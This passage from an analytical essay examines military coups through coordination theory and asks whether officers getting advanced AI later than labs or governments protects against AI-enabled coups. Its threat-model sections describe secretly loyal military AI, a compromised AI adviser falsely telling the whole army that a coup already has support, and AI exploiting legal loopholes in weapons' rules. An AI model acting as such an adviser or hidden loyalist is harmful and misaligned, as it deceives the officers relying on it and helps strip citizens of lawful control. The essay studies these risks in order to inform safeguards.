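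His interviews in Ghana support this view. Officers from both sides of several coups told him that their politics had little to do with which side they took, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review by the historian Danny Orbach (2017). They thought about their own interests and their duty to their soldiers, and chose whoever seemed more likely to win. That would also explain why most coups cause few deaths, since officers do not want to lose their men fighting their own army, especially on the losing side.

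Singh models this with a game in which two players prefer different outcomes, but each would rather match the other than choose differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two battalion commanders must each decide whether to join a coup. One of them prefers the government. He values the result at 2 if both stay loyal, 1 if both join, and 0 if they end up on opposite sides. If he thinks the other will join with probability *q*, joining is worth *q* to him on average and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *q*). So he will join, despite disliking the plotters, if he is more than two-thirds sure that his colleague will. A commander who likes the plotters, and has the opposite values, needs to be only more than one-third sure.

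In this model, plotters can win without changing anyone's opinion of them if they can raise *q*. Generals should be better at this than captains because they know more of their fellow commanders and can credibly claim wide support. Albrecht and colleagues tested this by comparing attempts led by officers already in the political elite, such as chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, with attempts led by officers outside it.

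| Who led the attempt, 1950–2017 | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | 191 | About 146 | 76.4% |
| Other officers | 286 | About 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

Singh's own data show a similar overall rate, with 238 successes in 471 attempts. Both counts probably overstate the plotters' chances, because they leave out plots that officers abandoned or that the authorities stopped before anyone acted openly.

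The gap between insiders and outsiders fits the coordination theory, but it would also fit the idea of a coup as a battle, since generals command more troops. Coups won by tiny forces are harder to explain as battles. A footnote in Forethought's paper lists three from the work of political scientist Erica De Bruin. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

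Larger forces have failed to seize power. In February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers led by lieutenants and captains occupied much of central Tokyo, but they gave up within days. In August 1991, the Soviet Union's most senior officers backed a coup that collapsed almost at once. According to Orbach's account of Singh's research, Boris Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were elderly generals whom nobody supported. The plotters had the stronger force, but they doubted that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

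Forethought picked these small victories because they succeeded, so they show that such victories are possible but not how common they are. The one in Gabon also lasted only days before French troops restored the president. The plotters claimed to have the support of Gabon's soldiers, but that gave a foreign army no reason to stand aside.

### How a tenth of an army can be enough

Filan doubted that somebody with a third of the military could beat somebody with two-thirds. Davidson agreed that it would be impossible if the two-thirds all knew they were on the same side, but usually they don't. If a tenth of the army storms the important buildings and frightens the key commanders into silence, the rest hear only that the new leader has won. Each of them may privately support the old government, but it is dangerous to ask colleagues whether they agree.

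Davidson relies on the same arithmetic when he remarks that a secretly loyal tenth of the military's AI systems could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing. Soldiers hold back because they are unsure of one another, but the robots would hold back because their designers had told them to stay out of constitutional crises.

The nine-tenths therefore help the plotter only because of how their designers chose to build them. If those robots were built to act against anyone who used force unlawfully, the plotter would have to fight a battle outnumbered nine to one. That design is also dangerous, because somebody has to decide what counts as unlawful. Forethought warns that even a court could stage a coup if enough powerful AI deferred to it.

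### Better AI or good enough AI

The first premise of the timing argument can be true in two ways. One is the *better-AI rule*, under which power goes to whoever has the stronger AI at the time of the contest. Hacking is the clearest example, since an attacker gets in if his model finds a flaw that the defender's model has missed. If the armed forces get each model late, officers enter that contest with the weaker AI.

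Under the *threshold rule*, AI only has to be good enough for a particular job, even if someone else has better AI. The obvious job is replacing soldiers who might refuse orders. A general could do this with machines that can hold a building and obey him, and a lab's newer model would not make them less obedient. Getting advanced AI late delays when an army reaches this threshold but does not prevent it.

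Forethought does not draw this distinction, but its paper contains both kinds of reasoning. On exclusive access, it argues that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because different actors could keep one another in check, so the danger comes from a gap in capabilities. The paper also discusses replacing soldiers with loyal AI. That would be dangerous even if every lab and ministry had an equally good model, because it would remove the human reluctance to follow illegal orders.

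Planning a coup falls mostly under the threshold rule, since the plan only has to be good enough. Persuading undecided officers is closer to the better-AI rule, since the government will be trying to persuade them too, but the quality of a message matters less if the officers don't believe the sender.

### Four cases

The difference between the two rules is easiest to see with one lead and two response times. Suppose that a lab first runs a new model on 1 January and that officers get the same model on 1 July, so the lab leads by six months. Assume also that:

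- the officers act as soon as they are able to win;
- nobody else seizes power in the meantime;
- the lab and the government use their lead only to build a defence that runs on the new model, such as software that finds and removes intruders on military networks;
- this defence takes either two months or twelve months to put in place.

Under the better-AI rule, the two-month defence is ready on 1 March, four months before the officers get the model. If the same delays apply to later models, the defenders stay ahead, because at any time they are using a model that is two months old while the officers are using one that is six months old.

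The twelve-month defence is not ready until the following January, so from July to December the officers have the new model and face no defence built with it. Even then they keep an advantage, because the defence runs on twelve-month-old models. The lab has the best AI in the country throughout, but does not turn it into protection fast enough.

Under the threshold rule, suppose that the January model is good enough to control machines that can replace a few battalions, and that the officers have such machines by July. No army is close to having them, as the evidence on autonomous weapons showed, so the real delay could be much longer than six months. Neither the two-month defence, in place since March, nor the twelve-month defence, once it arrives, detects an intruder, because a general who gives orders to machines under his own command has not broken into any network.

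| | Defence ready after 2 months | Defence ready after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI wins | Officers shut out | Officers can win from July |
| Good enough AI wins | Officers can win from July | Officers can win from July |

The delay shuts the officers out in one of the four cases. A longer delay would help only under the better-AI rule. If the officers had to wait two years instead of six months, even the defence that takes twelve months would be ready in time. Under the threshold rule, the longer wait would only postpone when they could win, from six months after the lab to two years after it.

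The delay still has some value. A government could use the two years to decide who may command the machines, though that is a different response from the one assumed here. The lab's leaders or the president might also seize power during the wait, so the weak form of the timing argument, that officers are less likely than others to be first, still holds under the threshold rule. The strong form holds only if the better-AI rule applies, a defence comes quickly, or a rival takes power before the officers can.

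### A coup with an adviser and no robots

Replacing soldiers would take very capable AI, but Forethought describes a coup scenario that needs no automated army. In it, a compromised AI adviser tells the whole force at once that the coup already has the military's support.

The story follows from Singh's theory. In the two-commander example, the plotters had to raise each commander's estimate of *q* above two-thirds. A shared adviser could do that for every commander at once, and each would know that the others were hearing the same thing. Forethought cites Singh when it argues that AI could help a leader make a coup seem inevitable.

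For this to work, the adviser only has to be good enough for officers to trust it and common enough for most of them to use it. The army's own purchases would meet both conditions. The quality of the plotters' AI matters only if they don't already run the adviser and have to break into the system, since a well-defended network might keep them out.

Past coups give reason to doubt that controlling one channel would be enough. In Turkey in July 2016, plotters seized the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, much as Singh's theory would advise, but the coup still failed. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country cannot expect to silence their opponents, so both sides must compete to be believed. An officer who gets surprising advice from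 an AI can also phone a colleague to check it.

A coup can also fail because officers stay loyal to the government, even when the plotters' messaging succeeds. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, discusses a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana from Singh's research. The plotters gained control of outgoing messages, and senior officers did not oppose them. The coup failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. Singh treats the case as evidence that messaging works, since the plotters came so close to succeeding. Rabinowitz thinks it shows that loyalty can matter more than coordination.

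Orbach also doubts Singh's claim that ideology hardly matters, which he traces partly to the choice of cases. Singh's dataset starts in 1950, so it leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and seven of the eight attempts he studied closely took place in Ghana. The officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Many of those colleagues wavered until the radio announced that Hitler was alive, after which even some supporters of the plot deserted it. In Tokyo in 1936, the army's leaders were divided over a rebellion until the emperor ordered them to put it down, because hardly anyone could openly defy a man whom the country considered divine.

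These cases fit a broader version of the theory, in which officers still guess what their colleagues will do, but partly from what they know those colleagues believe. An AI adviser that announced a coup would therefore be most convincing in an army where officers already thought their colleagues might support one, and might seem to be malfunctioning in an army that thought a coup absurd. Years of good advice could make officers trust the machine over their own judgement of their colleagues, but there is no historical case to test that.

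### Raising the threshold

A defender of the timing argument can answer that the level of AI a military bid needs may rise. Those who get AI first can use their lead to make it harder for officers to seize power, so that a model that would have been good enough in January no longer is by July.

The length of the delay depends on how far the defenders raise the threshold. If the task an attacker's model must complete becomes *k* times as long, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the officers have to wait another 4 × log₂(*k*) months. That is four months if the task becomes twice as long and a year if it becomes eight times as long. Because a single improvement only postpones the danger, the defenders must keep raising the threshold as fast as the officers' models improve to keep them out. The better-AI rule and the race between lead and response time then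 apply again.

Other defences do not weaken as models improve. If several officials have to approve orders to autonomous weapons, as Forethought recommends, a general with a brilliant model still needs the others' approval. In the four cases above, an approval requirement that took effect in March would stop the officers even under the threshold rule, unless they could hack the approval system or recruit the other signatories, but one that took twelve months to agree would come too late.

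But writing such a rule doesn't require a better model than the army's. The lead helps only by giving a government warning and time, and a government could have started before any lab had the model. Forethought therefore wants its safeguards in place when AI can first meaningfully help with a coup. With the approvals already in place, an army that got AI on the same day as everyone else would be no more dangerous than one two years behind, which would still be dangerous if nobody had used the delay to write them.

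Building military AI to obey the law would also mean plotters needed more capable AI, so officers' later access to it would matter again. Forethought expects plotters to offer legal and moral justifications for their orders, as they have in past coups, and thinks a leader with a much stronger AI adviser might find a loophole that a military AI would accept but no human soldier would take seriously. Officers whose adviser was no better than the AI in their weapons would find this harder than a lab executive or a president whose adviser was far ahead of it.

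### Why soldiers in rich democracies refuse

The historical record suggests a different answer, which does not depend on who has what AI. Coups are uncommon, and very uncommon in rich democracies. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about 4 attempts per 100 country-years. By Singh's figures, 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000, as did 67 per cent in Latin America and half in Asia. Albrecht and colleagues list 477 attempts, of which only 15 were in Europe, and four of those 15 succeeded.

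Wealth explains part of this. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* found that 22 of the 29 coups and coup attempts in roughly six years from 2010 were in countries in the bottom tier of the UN's human development ranking. But Thailand, one of the world's fastest-growing economies since 1960, has had around twenty coups since 1932, the latest in 2014. A history of coups also matters, because soldiers and some civilians come to see a coup as an acceptable way to change the government.

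*Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, which presents a student project at the London School of Economics, reports that the strongest predictor of coup risk across 150 countries was how much influence the military already had in government, which was more than six times as important as the next factor. The ranking could reflect the choice of variables and methods, but Singh's theory makes it plausible, because officers who already help to govern can easily imagine one another agreeing to take over.

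Public opinion seems to be a weaker barrier than soldiers' expectations of one another. The reviewer for Good Authority once argued that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most people strongly rejected military rule. Singh disagreed, and the reviewer later wrote that she had been wrong to think such surveys could predict whether people would support a coup. The crowds in Turkey show that civilians can still matter once a coup is under way.

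In a country like the United States, where officers expect one another to refuse, *q* in the earlier example is close to zero. An AI planner alone would not change that expectation, nor would most other tools officers are likely to get soon. In a country where coups are common, *q* may at times already be above the threshold without AI, in which case it makes no difference how long officers there wait for AI.

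The timing argument therefore matters most in rich democracies, where AI would have to do something that officers cannot do now. Once robots have replaced the infantry, the value of *q* for human soldiers no longer matters to a general.

AI could also weaken soldiers' refusal to join a coup before any robots arrive. Forethought expects mass job losses, sharper rivalry between countries and new political quarrels, and cites research that links coups to political instability. It also compares AI to oil, because a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies may have less reason to keep ordinary taxpayers content, as has happened in some countries rich in natural resources. Such a government could drift towards a mixture of democracy and autocracy, where coups are more common. Forethought offers these as possibilities, and rich democracies have been through severe unemployment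 without their armies taking over. If it is right, though, AI in the wider economy would affect officers' loyalties even if the army got its own models late.
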